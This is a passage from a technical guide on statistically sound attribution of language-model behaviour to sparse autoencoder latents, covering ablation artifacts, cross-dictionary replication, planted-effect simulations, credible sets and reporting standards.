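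Groups and single latents can go on the same e-BH list because the procedure remains valid when e-values are dependent. Adding {A, B} raises K to 90 and the threshold for one finding to 1,800. But reporting both A and {A, B} counts one discovery twice, so the researcher should decide beforehand how to count overlapping findings.

### Activations that the model never produces

The main objection to all of these tests is that ablation may push the model into states that ordinary text never creates. The model's response could then reflect its failure in those unusual states more than its normal operation. The measured drop is still good evidence of the ablation's effect, but weaker evidence of how the model normally behaves.

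Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that most of the variation in the middle-layer activations of the models they studied lies along a single direction. Their TopK SAEs reconstructed this direction from dozens of latents that each pointed partly along it and partly elsewhere. The other parts can cancel out. For example, two latents might contribute p + q and p − q, which add up to 2p. Removing the second leaves p + q, so the model receives a component q that the second latent had been cancelling.

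To test this, they took the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects and removed only the part of each latent's contribution outside the dominant direction. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage in four models, which suggests that most of the damage came from broken cancellations. Latents of this kind made up about 1% of those in use but accounted for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of the total ablation effect. The two Gemma models were the least affected. A researcher should therefore check whether a high-ranking latent partly lines up with the dominant direction.

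Joint ablation can be the more natural edit. Among the 1,000 support messages, B is on without A in only 8, while both are off in 792, so removing only A from an angry complaint creates a much rarer combination than removing both. The edited vector may still be unusual after joint ablation, because everything else about the complaint remains.

Mean ablation is a partial check on results from zero ablation. Li and Subramani used both methods on attention heads and whole blocks of the network, and the resulting drops in accuracy had a correlation of 0.97. For individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.86. They did not compare the two methods on latents. Another check is to replace the latent's activation with its value on a paired message, such as the same message without the complaint.

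The researcher can also remove a quarter, half and three quarters of a latent's activation. If the effect grows steadily from small edits, it is less likely to be an artifact of putting the model in an unusual state. Gradient attribution should predict the effects of these small edits well. A sudden jump near full removal is harder to interpret, because it could be such an artifact or could mean that other parts of the model can no longer compensate. In that case, the researcher can edit the text instead, writing messages that activate only A or only B. If apologies still follow A's direction in these messages, the ablation result probably reflects how the model normally works.

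## Repeat the analysis on other dictionaries and on planted effects

An ablation result for latent A can be correct and still depend on the particular SAE that contains A. Geneticists can look up the same variant in a new group of patients because it has a fixed position in human DNA, but retraining an SAE produces new latents in a new order, and A may not be among them. Researchers can therefore check the result by repeating the analysis on other dictionaries. But a faulty method can make the same mistake on every dictionary, so they should also test the method on outputs they have simulated, where they know the cause.

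### How many latents come back after retraining

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each matching. Only 42% of the latents were shared.

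Comparing more seeds turned up only a few more matches. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, each with about 131,000 latents, shared 30% of them. The overlap fell with wider dictionaries and more active latents per token, and rose with longer training.

The unmatched latents are often interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted where it fired with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. A researcher with only the second SAE would probably not have considered the first latent as a candidate.

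*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80, where PW-MCC is the average absolute cosine similarity between paired decoder directions. This doesn't contradict the 42%, because an average similarity is a more lenient measure than the share of latents that pass two thresholds. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half as wide, read a different part of the model, and chose the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC.

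The score is flawed for this purpose because it ignores signs. It counts two opposite directions as a perfect match, although latents with opposite directions have opposite effects when they fire.

The average also hides a large difference between rare and common latents. The table covers matched pairs from two TopK SAEs.

| Firings per million tokens | Pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
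| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A latent for a rare situation is therefore the least likely to reappear, even if it matters a lot when the situation arises.

The two studies differ on which kind of SAE is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues got their highest scores from TopK and BatchTopK on Pythia-160M. Researchers should measure stability for their own SAE instead of inferring it from the SAE's type.

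Song and colleagues also show that retraining can change the latents even when every run recovers the true features closely. In a synthetic test with 80 true features and 160 latents, the learned directions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but the similarity between two runs was only 0.77. When there are more latents than true features, several latents can fit one feature about equally well, and which one fits best varies from run to run.

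Changing the SAE's width causes a related problem, because a wider SAE may split a latent into several, and a one-to-one pairing can find only one of them. Suvorikova and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues (2025) matched latents across widths by decoder similarity and concluded that *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

### Follow a latent's share into another dictionary

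Suvorikova and colleagues replace the one-to-one pairing with a transport plan, which can divide a latent among several counterparts. Each latent j in the first SAE gets a weight aⱼ, its share of the SAE's total squared activation. Each latent k in the second SAE gets a weight bₖ in the same way. Moving weight from j to k has a cost:

cⱼₖ = 2 × (1 − activation similarity of j and k)

The mismatch between two latents is 0 if they have the same activation pattern and 2 if they never fire together. The plan is a table of nonnegative amounts Pⱼₖ, where Pⱼₖ is the weight moved from latent j in the first SAE to latent k in the second. Row j adds up to aⱼ and column k adds up to bₖ, so the plan accounts for all the weight in both SAEs. The method picks the table that minimizes the total mismatch, weighted by Pⱼₖ, plus a small penalty that favors spreading the weight out. The fraction of latent j's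 weight that goes to latent k is then Pⱼₖ/aⱼ.

Suppose one dictionary has a single latent M for delivery complaints, while another has A and C from the support example, which fire on 20% and 2.5% of messages. All three activate at 1 when they fire. M's activation similarity is 0.94 with A and 0.33 with C, so a one-to-one pairing would match M with A and leave C unmatched. If these were the only latents, the transport plan would send 89% of M's weight to A and 11% to C, which are their shares of M's firings. In a full dictionary, the plan has to divide weight among all the latents, so the fractions are less exact.

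The fractions also depend on the direction of the comparison. In two SAEs for a tiny model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues found two latents that fire most on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. A researcher who attributed a behavior to the first latent could apply the claim to the second, but about half of the second latent's activity would come from something else.

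The fractions come with confidence intervals. For each document, the method calculates how much the estimated fraction would shift if similar documents were slightly more common. The standard error is the standard deviation of these shifts divided by the square root of the number of documents. In a synthetic test of a related method that resamples whole documents, 95% intervals contained the true value 94.5% to 95.5% of the time. In another test, where a few rare documents had a large effect on the estimates, coverage fell well below 95%. Coverage could also fall for a latent that fires on only a handful of messages.

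The intervals include uncertainty from the choice of documents but not from the choice of seed. For one comparison between two topics, the standard error was 0.0018 from the choice of documents and 0.0038 from the choice of seed, the latter estimated from five seeds. An interval based on documents alone would therefore have been less than half as wide as it should have been.

The same formula works for groups, with the researcher adding up the weight going from one group to another and dividing it by the first group's total. As before, they should choose the groups on one set of messages and estimate the fraction on another. The fractions also depend on the kind of text. In the children's-story model, they differed between stories about animals and those about families in 91 of 120 tests.

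With activation costs, the researcher would miss a match between A in one dictionary and a latent like C in another. For a claim about interventions, it is better to base the costs on decoder similarity, and the intervals are valid for that choice too. A high fraction still doesn't show that two latents have the same effect on the model, so the researcher has to repeat the ablation.

### A group with a steadier effect than its best-known member

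The clearest example of a repeated ablation comes from particle physics. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a model trained on light pulses recorded by IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. They trained four SAEs with 1,024 latents each, differing only in their seeds. They also trained a small network, the uncertainty head, to predict from the model's summary of an event how far off the model's estimate of the neutrino's direction would be.

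Some pulses are marked "auxiliary" because the detector didn't fully digitize them, and these are more likely to be noise. Latents that fire on events full of auxiliary pulses should make the uncertainty head predict a larger error, so removing these latents should lower the predicted error. The researchers tested the best single latent of this kind and also the group of all latents whose average activation rose almost steadily with the share of auxiliary pulses (135 latents in the first SAE).

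| What the researchers removed | Change in predicted log error | SAEs in which the effect passed |
|---|---|---|
| Single auxiliary latent | −0.059 in the first SAE, −0.011 and −0.015 in two others | 1 of the 3 with such a latent |
| Auxiliary group | −0.085 to −0.093 | 4 of 4 |
| Single "bright and clean" latent | +0.31 in the first SAE | 4 of 4 |

To pass, an effect had to be at least 0.02 in size, have the expected sign, and exceed the effects of matched controls. A researcher who used only the first SAE would have found that one auxiliary latent had about two thirds of the group's effect. In the two other SAEs with a similar latent, that latent had only 12% to 18% of the group's effect.

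The group also contained different latents in each SAE, but the same rule defined it each time. A researcher with a support model could likewise define a group by a rule that works in any dictionary, such as "every latent whose average activation rises with the severity of the complaint", and reapply it after each retraining.

But a group can also be less consistent across SAEs than a single latent. The single latent for bright, clean events (those with a lot of light and few auxiliary pulses) passed in all four SAEs. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also tested a group for clean events on the part of the model that predicts direction. Removing the group had almost no effect in three SAEs but changed the output by about 10 degrees in the fourth, where the selection rule had included a latent that the SAE needed for reconstruction in general. Researchers should therefore inspect a group's members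 in every new dictionary.

A latent for bright, clean events appeared in every SAE the researchers trained with two, four or eight times as many latents as the model's summary has entries. It was missing from two SAEs trained only to preserve the predicted direction, which is reasonable because the direction prediction hardly used that information.

### When the type of SAE changes the result

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compared SAE types using latents that fire on one word and its variants, so it is clear what a counterpart in another SAE should do. They ablated each latent wherever it fired and measured the model's logit for its word. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer and SAE, ablating these latents lowered the logit significantly more than ablating control latents did.

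They also used the activations at the same layer to estimate the word's rank among all possible tokens before and after the ablation. The last column gives the percentage of latents whose word stayed within twice its original rank, so a high percentage means that removing a latent usually had little effect on that rank.

| Model | SAEs | Layers with a significant effect | Word's rank hardly changed |
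|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

Cho and colleagues conclude that latents from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs, are locally redundant, meaning that when one is lost, others make up for it. They describe this as a difference between SAE types on the same model. But these tests used Llama Scope only on the Llama and DeepSeek models, so the difference could come from the models instead.

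The comparison is fairer on Gemma-3-1B because both types of SAE were applied to the same model. Ablation had a significant effect in twice as many layers with the BatchTopK SAEs, and far fewer words kept their rank. On Gemma-2-2B, the two types gave nearly the same results. So the SAE type can change the outcome of an ablation, but doesn't always.

The cause of the difference is unclear. Among 627 pairs of latents for the same word, those from BatchTopK had larger effects than those from Gemma Scope, which uses the JumpReLU activation function. But when Cho and colleagues compared 142 cases in which only the activation function differed, JumpReLU gave larger effects than TopK, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.036). They therefore suspect that the difference comes from the training data, the width or other training details.

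### How many dictionaries are enough?

Song and colleagues found that two or three runs give a stable average for PW-MCC, but a claim about one latent or group needs more runs. Suppose an effect appears in all four of a researcher's dictionaries. Even if its chance of appearing in any one dictionary were only 47%, it would appear in all four about 5% of the time. If the researcher chose the latent because of its effect in the first dictionary, that dictionary shouldn't count, and three out of three is consistent with a chance as low as 37%. The sizes of the effects are more informative than the count. The auxiliary group's four effects differ by less than a tenth, which would be unlikely if the effect depended heavily on the seed.

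Using public SAEs avoids retraining, but they may not be independent repeats. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed.

A repeat may fail because the new dictionary has no counterpart for the latent, as in the fourth neutrino SAE, or because removing the counterpart does little. In the first case, the researcher should look for the missing content in other latents, using a transport plan or the rule that defined the group. In the second, another latent may be acting as a backup, which a joint ablation could reveal.

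### Plant an effect and see whether the method finds it

Agreement between dictionaries can't show that a 95% credible set contains a cause 95% of the time. For that, the researcher needs many cases with known causes, and can create them from real activations:

1. Record the latents' activations on real messages, with one row per message. Leave these values unchanged, so that the correlations and the many zeros stay realistic.
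2. Choose a latent at random as the true cause.
3. Simulate an output for each message by multiplying the cause's activation by a chosen effect and adding random noise.
4. Run the whole procedure on this output, including the shortlist, the grouping and any filters.
5. Record how many sets the procedure reports and whether each contains the cause.
6. Repeat this about 1,000 times, with a new cause and new noise each time.

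The planted effect should be about as strong as the real one. To produce a z-score of 6 with 1,000 messages, as for latent A, the planted cause has to explain about 3.5% of the variation in the output. If several messages come from the same customer, they should share part of the noise. The researcher should also do some runs with no planted effect, in which every reported set is a false finding.

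This recipe can test credible sets and knockoffs, because both work from recorded activations and outputs, but not ablation, because the language model doesn't produce the simulated output.

### 880 hits in 1,000 runs

Suppose the procedure reports exactly one 95% credible set in each of 1,000 runs, and 880 of these sets contain the planted cause. The estimated coverage is 0.88, with a standard error of

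√(0.88 × 0.12 / 1,000) ≈ 0.010

The sets miss the cause 12% of the time instead of 5%, and the 95% confidence interval for their coverage runs from 0.86 to 0.90. If the true coverage were 0.95, the researcher would expect 950 hits with a standard error of about 7, so 880 is ten standard errors too low.

With only 100 runs and 88 hits, the interval would run from 0.82 to 0.94. That barely excludes 0.95, so 1,000 runs are worth the extra computation.

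Runs without a reported set need to be counted separately, because coverage is calculated only over runs with one. If the procedure had reported a set in only 900 of the 1,000 runs, 880 hits would give 98% coverage. The reported sets would be reliable, but the procedure would still have missed the cause in 12% of all runs.

The researcher should next check whether the cause was on the shortlist in the 120 misses. If the shortlist left out the cause in about 7% of the runs, that alone would explain the result, because 0.93 × 0.95 is 0.88. A longer shortlist would then help. If the cause was usually on the shortlist, the problem is more likely in the model behind the credible set. Raising the stated level from 95% to 99% may increase the coverage, but new simulations would have to confirm this.

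### Selecting strong signals biases the coverage

Hutchinson, Watson and Wallace (2020), in *Improving the coverage of credible sets in Bayesian genetic fine-mapping*, ran tests like this on real human DNA sequences. In each simulation, they chose one variant as the cause, generated 5,000 replicate credible sets, and counted how many contained it.

They found that stated probabilities were often wrong because geneticists choose to analyze stretches of DNA with small p-values, where the true effects tend to be larger than the method assumes. Variants with larger effects are easier to tell apart from their neighbors, so the sets usually had higher coverage than stated. In one example, a 90% set of eight variants actually had 97% coverage, and four variants were enough for 90%. But when the smallest p-value was above 0.0001, the sets had lower coverage than stated.

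Hutchinson and colleagues also provide a faster method that simulates z-scores directly. If latent j is the cause and has an expected z-score of μ, every other candidate's expected z-score is μ times its correlation with j. The random errors in the z-scores have the same correlations as the latents. The method repeats the simulation with each plausible candidate as the cause and averages the coverage, giving more weight to more probable candidates.

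For A and B, with a correlation of 0.95, suppose A is the cause and has an expected z-score of 6. A calculation with the earlier settings gives these 95% credible sets:

| Credible set | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| {A, B} | 79% |
| {A} | 20% |
| {B} | under 1% |

Actual coverage is above 99%, because a set has to include whole latents and its total probability usually exceeds 95%. The fast method uses the same linear model as the credible set, so it can't reveal errors in that model.

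Picking 50 candidates from 16,384 latents is also a selection step, so the simulation should include it. If researchers rank the latents by their correlation with the output, each run should draw the cause from the whole dictionary and repeat the ranking. A simulation that plants the cause only among shortlisted latents would miss the cases in which the ranking leaves it out.

### Plant a split concept

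Successes have to be counted differently when a concept is split across latents. The researcher can plant the same effect in both latents, such as A and C. As in the earlier example, SuSiE may then report them as two causes or miss C, depending on the amount of data. Both results count as successes because every reported set contains a planted cause.

The researcher should therefore also count how many findings the procedure reports per planted concept and how often a finding includes both pieces. If the procedure merges split latents before the analysis, most runs should produce one finding that includes both pieces.

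Hutchinson and colleagues tested two causes at once but no more, because the number of possible definitions of coverage grows with the number of causes. They counted a set as correct if it contained at least one cause. When the two causes were strongly correlated, the sets' coverage exceeded the stated level. That result is relevant to pairs like A and B, while A and C are more like the study's nearly uncorrelated pairs.

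### Hide the cause

The researcher can test what happens when the dictionary lacks the cause by planting an effect in a latent and then deleting that latent from the data. A more realistic test plants the effect in a latent that appears in a second SAE but has no counterpart in the first. Paulo and Belrose found many such latents. Every credible set is then wrong, so the useful figure is how often the procedure still gives some latent a probability above 0.9.

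Results from genetics are mixed. In *Improving fine-mapping by modeling infinitesimal effects*, Cui, Elzur and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that the stated probabilities stayed as accurate when quality filters removed some of the true causes. But in *FINEMAP-miss*, Kartau and Pirinen (2025) found that partly missing data can make the probabilities much less accurate. They combined simulated studies of 100,000 people each. Only one study had data on the true cause, while most other variants had data from all of them. FINEMAP, a program similar to SuSiE, was "severely miscalibrated", meaning that among variants with a given stated probability, far fewer were true causes than that probability implied.

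A neighbor with no effect of its own can look more important than the cause only because more people contributed to its estimate. Each cause explained 0.1% of the variation in the trait, so with 100,000 people its expected z-score is √100, or 10. A neighbor that has a correlation of 0.9 with the cause and data from 200,000 people has an expected z-score of 0.9 × √200, or 12.7.

The same thing could happen with latents if a researcher adds new candidates halfway through a project, records their activations only on later messages, and then combines all the z-scores. The older candidates would have an unfair advantage. Kartau and Pirinen correct for this by tracking which study contributed to which variant, but a researcher with a language model can run the early messages again.

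In Kartau and Pirinen's work, the true cause was always present in one study, so their result doesn't show what happens when a cause is missing altogether. Researchers would need to measure that on their own dictionary.

### Many small effects

Cui and colleagues also found a problem that did not appear in simpler simulations. They ran SuSiE and FINEMAP on ten traits, first with 100,000 people and then with all 366,000 in the same collection. With SuSiE, 15% of the variants with a probability above 0.9 in the smaller sample fell below 0.1 in the full one. With FINEMAP, 12% did. If the probabilities had been right, only about 2% of the high-probability variants would have been false. The variants that failed to replicate were also less likely to lie in DNA with a known function, which suggests that many were not true causes.

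In simulations that followed the programs' assumptions, the failure rate was about as low as expected. To find out what differed in the real data, Cui and colleagues broke the assumptions in several ways. Errors in the genetic data and an unusual distribution of large effects made no difference. Adding many small effects mattered most. When these accounted for 75% of the trait's heritability, only about 80% of the variants with a probability of at least 0.9 were true causes, instead of the expected 97%. A variant with no effect can look important if it correlates with several variants that each have a small effect.

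Ordinary regression also produced errors when the researchers did not correct for differences between groups of people. Customer messages in two languages could cause the same problem if the languages differ in both which latents fire and how often the model apologizes.

Cui and colleagues' remedy, SuSiE-inf, gives every variant a small random effect in addition to the few large ones:

y = X(b + v) + e

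Here b contains the large effects, v the small ones, and e the noise. SuSiE-inf lowered the failure rate substantially, though not to the level of the ideal simulations, and it reported 42% fewer credible sets. The susieR package now includes SuSiE-inf. Stephens Lab's *Fine-mapping with SuSiE-ash and SuSiE-inf* demonstrates it and a newer model, SuSiE-ash, on simulated data in which 23 of 5,000 variants have effects of very different sizes.

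A behavior of a language model may well depend on many latents, so planted effects should include this case. Cui and colleagues gave small effects to 1% of the variants, equivalent to about 160 latents in a dictionary of 16,384. The researcher can add small effects on that many latents to the one large effect and check whether coverage falls. Other planted effects could level off at high activations or require two latents at once.

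The replication failure rate is also easy to compute for latents, because the researcher doesn't need to know the true cause. The researcher runs the analysis on a random quarter of the messages and again on all of them, then counts the latents whose probability drops from above 0.9 to below 0.1.

This check can't catch a mistake that more data would reinforce. In the earlier example, where the cause U had no latent of its own, more messages only strengthened the mistaken case for A. A retrained SAE might expose the error if it included a latent for U.

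## Choose how finely to report and write the statement

Even with a well-tested procedure, the researcher must decide which latents to name. In the support example, the credible-set calculation gave latent A a weight of 0.74 and latent B a weight of 0.26. Naming A alone is more useful than naming the pair, but it has a 26% chance of being wrong even if every assumption holds. Naming the pair is almost certainly right. Naming all 50 latents on a shortlist would be safer still, but too broad to be of much use.

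### Why the best group size depends on the data

Spector and Janson give an example of two variables with a correlation of 0.99, where only the first affects the outcome. If the first variable's expected z-score is 5, a test of the pair almost always detects the effect, but a test of the first variable given the second does so only about 5% of the time. A researcher who had decided beforehand to test variables one at a time would usually report nothing. The individual test reaches 80% power only when the expected z-score is about 22. At that strength, a researcher who had decided to test only the pair would give a less specific answer than the data allow. The right choice therefore depends on the size of the effect, which nobody knows before looking at the outcomes.

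Testing groups of several sizes and then keeping only the narrowest findings can also raise the share that are false. *Catch me if you can* (Gablenz and Sabatti, 2023) gives an example with ten findings, two of them false. Five of the true findings are wide groups that contain a narrower finding, so a researcher who wants the most precise list drops them as redundant. Both false findings are among the five that remain, so the false share rises from 20% to 40%.

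The researcher should therefore fix the list of possible groups in advance, then choose among them with a method that controls errors in the final selection.

### Bayesian linear programming

Spector and Janson's method, Bayesian linear programming, makes this choice. It needs a list of candidate groups, the probability p that each group contains at least one latent with an effect, a value w for each group, and an error limit. It then reports the groups that maximize

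the sum of p × w over all reported groups

without exceeding the error limit or putting any latent in two reported groups. By default, w is one divided by the number of latents in the group, so a pair counts for half as much as a single latent.

The probabilities can come from any Bayesian analysis. With SuSiE, the researcher adds the members' weights within each part, then combines the parts with the earlier formula for a single latent's PIP. The support example has only one effect, so the probability for {A, B} is 0.74 + 0.26, or nearly 1.

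| Group | Probability | Value if true | Expected value | Limit of 5% per finding | Limit of 30% per finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.74 | 1 | 0.74 | too uncertain | reported |
| {B} | 0.26 | 1 | 0.26 | too uncertain | too uncertain |
| {A, B} | nearly 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | reported | overlaps with {A}, which has a higher expected value |

If each finding can have at most a 5% chance of being wrong, only the pair qualifies, because its probability is at least 0.95. If the limit is 30%, A alone also qualifies and has the higher expected value. The choice switches to A at a limit of 26%, so a report that names A should state the limit used.

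The main version of the method instead limits the false discovery rate, which is an average over the whole list. If the analysis also has five nearly certain findings, adding {A} makes the expected share of false findings 0.26/6, or 4.3%, so the method would report {A} at a limit of 5%. Spector and Janson call this "free-riding" on the strong findings and suggest excluding groups with a probability below 0.5, but {A} would pass that cutoff. A limit per finding is safer if readers will act on the findings one at a time.

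### What counts as half a finding

Dividing by group size makes sense if the members are distinct hypotheses. Spector and Janson defend it in genetics because a drug aimed at the wrong variant instead of the right one may do nothing, even if the two are strongly correlated. A and B are distinct in this sense, since ablating B leaves A's direction in place.

The case of A and C is different because both latents add the same vector to the reconstruction. Counting {A, C} as half a finding would penalize the researcher for the way the SAE split a direction. If the researcher merges the two beforehand, they count as one candidate, whose probability of 0.98 satisfies the 5% limit without including B.

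### Candidate groups and computing time

A shortlist of 50 latents has more than a quadrillion possible groups, so the researcher has to supply a smaller list of candidate groups. Spector and Janson recommend combining the output of many clustering methods. For latents, the list could include clusters by correlation at several cutoffs, clusters by effect on the output, and each latent on its own.

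To save time, the program first allows a group to be partly reported, with any fraction between 0 and 1. In tests with more than 50,000 candidate groups, nearly all the fractions were exactly 0 or 1, and a second, much smaller calculation decided the rest.

### Gains on genetic data

Spector and Janson applied the method to an existing SuSiE analysis of about 337,000 people and 19 million variants. For heart disease, height and two kinds of cholesterol, it raised the number of discoveries by about 15% to 20%, or by 30% to 50% when weighted by group size. The extra step took less than a minute per trait. A separate study in a public catalog supported 45% to 65% of the new findings, a similar rate to the original findings.

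These gains required no new data. SuSiE normally reports each part's credible set separately, while the linear program can combine evidence across parts. For example, a latent with a weight of 0.8 in each of two parts has an overall probability of 0.96, although each part's 95% set would have to include other latents as well. In the support example, there is only one effect, and the linear program returns the same pair as the credible set.

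Spector and Janson warn that the method is "only as good as its inputs". If the real cause isn't among the candidates, more messages can push A's probability to 0.99, and the program will then report A at a 5% limit. They suggest replacing uncertain probabilities with lower bounds. For example, if simulations show that 95% sets contain the planted cause only 88% of the time, the researcher shouldn't treat a stated 0.95 as meeting a 5% limit.

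Gablenz and Sabatti offer a version that doesn't need a Bayesian model. It takes an e-value for each group as input, so it could use the e-values from joint ablation. Unlike in the Bayesian version, adding candidate groups raises the threshold, and ten times as many groups means a threshold ten times as high. The group e-value must also come from a test of the whole group. If it were an average of the members' e-values, the group would never be reported, because at least one member would have an e-value as high as the average and the method chooses narrower findings over broader ones.

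### What to put in the report

1. State which claim the evidence supports, and for what kind of text. Guo and colleagues proved that associations in ordinary text don't generally determine the effect of an intervention, so a reader who plans to remove a behavior needs to know which kind of evidence the report contains.

2. Describe the candidate pool and the screening, because a latent that the screening removed can't appear in the result. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied how Gemma-3-4B represents the assistant and the characters it plays. Their filters cut the latents at one layer from 11,755 to 108. One filter kept latents that were active on at least 40% of samples, on the assumption that splitting divides a concept among about 2.5 latents. If a concept had split into four equal pieces, each would fire on about 25% of samples and drop out. Dupre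 la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe an earlier method that began with the latents whose activations differed most before and after fine-tuning. That step could miss a latent that fires equally in both models but has a different effect in each.

3. Give the grouping rule and its threshold, since one rule puts A with B and another puts A with C. Give the dictionary's size as well. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) used SAEs to break steering vectors into simpler parts. The number of usable parts rose from 7 to 33 as the number of latents increased, and the study treats that number as a setting to choose for the intended application.

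4. List every member of the group with its weight. Weights of 0.74 and 0.26 tell a colleague with time for one follow-up experiment to start with A, while equal weights would not.

5. Report the effect of ablating each member alone and all of them together, with intervals and matched controls, because the weights don't predict these effects.

6. Report results on other dictionaries. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compared 15 dictionaries in the same steering test. Only two did better than a simple difference between two averages. Dictionaries with the same width and sparsity but different random seeds differed by up to 18.4 points, and reconstruction quality didn't reveal in advance which would do well. A researcher with one dictionary could have reached either conclusion.

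7. Give the coverage measured with planted effects, because the stated 95% relies on assumptions that latents often violate.

8. Say what the method could not have found. Otherwise, readers may take the absence of a latent from the report as evidence that it has no effect.

### Keep two kinds of uncertainty apart

An interval computed from messages doesn't account for how the result would change if the SAE were retrained, and collecting more messages does little to reduce that variation. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared two topics using five SAEs, the standard error from the choice of documents and seeds together was about 0.0042. Using four times as many documents would lower it only to 0.0039, while using 20 SAEs roughly halved it.

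A report should give the interval from messages and the spread across dictionaries as separate figures. The weights of 0.74 and 0.26 reflect only uncertainty about messages. They apply only if the SAE contains A and B, and a retrained SAE may not.

This is also a reason to report groups. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that latents that don't reappear after retraining still tend to lie within a small set of directions that does reappear. Individually, these latents contributed little to reconstruction or prediction. If A is missing from a new dictionary, the researcher can check whether the new latents cover the same directions as A and B together.

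### A poor statement and a sound one

For these two statements, suppose the researcher excludes messages that quote an order number, so that C stays off, and again gets weights of 0.74 and 0.26. The ablation effects come from the earlier example. The intervals and the results on other dictionaries are also invented.

The poor statement is short:

> Latent A, the delivery-complaint feature, causes the model to apologize (probability 74%).

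The sound one takes four short paragraphs:

> On customer messages without an order number, the model's apologies depend jointly on latents A and B. Where both fire, ablating both lowers the log-probability of an apology by 1.4 (95% interval 1.2 to 1.6). Ablating A alone lowers it by 0.2 (0.1 to 0.3), ablating B alone lowers it by 0.1 (0.0 to 0.2), and ablating matched control pairs lowers it by 0.1 on average. A and B come from a shortlist of 50 latents, ranked by gradient on separate messages and grouped if their activations had a correlation above 0.9. If exactly one latent has an effect and that effect is linear, the probability that it is A is 0.74 and the probability that it is B is 0.26. In simulations with planted effects, 95% sets from this procedure contained the cause 88% of the time. In four retrained dictionaries, the same rules produced a group whose joint ablation lowered the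 log-probability of an apology by 1.1 to 1.5, while the largest effect of any single member ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. This analysis could not find causes in other layers, in the SAE's reconstruction error, or in latents outside the shortlist. It did not test latent C, which has the same direction as A and fires when a message quotes an order number.

| Poor statement | Sound statement | Reason for the change |
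|---|---|---|
| names A | names A and B | A's probability is too low for a 5% limit, and ablating A alone leaves most of the effect |
| calls A "the delivery-complaint feature" | uses no label | the label describes the texts that activate A, which may not be what the model responds to |
| "causes the model to apologize" | gives the size of each drop and the messages it applies to | "causes" could mean that A is necessary, that it is sufficient, or only that it has some effect |
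| "probability 74%" | gives the assumptions behind the weights and the measured coverage | the 74% assumes that only one latent has an effect, and the ablations suggest that both do |
| omits other dictionaries | gives the range over four of them | the joint effect is stable, but the effect of the top latent is not |
| omits limits | names the excluded messages, layers and latents | a reader might otherwise apply the result to messages with an order number |

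The sound statement could still be wrong, but it has the advantage that a colleague could check it by repeating the joint ablation or testing latent C.

### When one latent is enough

Suppose the company only wants a control that makes the model apologize less, and will judge it by the model's replies. Then it doesn't matter whether A is the only latent that could do this. The researcher needs to show that pushing against A's direction works on new messages and doesn't damage the replies in other ways.

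Splitting does little harm here. Danilov and colleagues point out that steering adds a signal, so it can work even if the latent is one of several that carry the concept. In their preliminary check, ablating single latents rarely changed the associated behavior. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that latents whose directions closely match a probe for the concept tend to steer about equally well. The company could therefore use either A or C.

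Anyone choosing a latent for steering should go by its effect on the model's output, not its label. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that latents with a strong, predictable effect on the output steered much better than latents that only fired on the right text. A latent may also steer in only one direction. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that many of the latents best at correcting a misaligned model had little ability to make a model misaligned.

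Successful steering doesn't justify a larger claim about the latent. Danilov and colleagues also steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers, and 72%, 60% and 40% of them passed the study's test for consistent effects. Some latents, but none of the random directions, made a character behave like an AI assistant, so a specific effect is better evidence than a consistent one. The company should also try simpler tools. In a review of the field, Shi and colleagues conclude that directions learned from labeled examples beat SAE latents on benchmarks for named concepts.

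### When naming one latent misleads

A monitor built on a single latent can miss many cases. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes an example in which the main latent for a concept fires on seven of ten examples and more specific latents cover the other three. A monitor that used only the main latent would miss 30% of cases, and they would always be the same kinds. For instance, a monitor that used only A would miss complaints with an order number.

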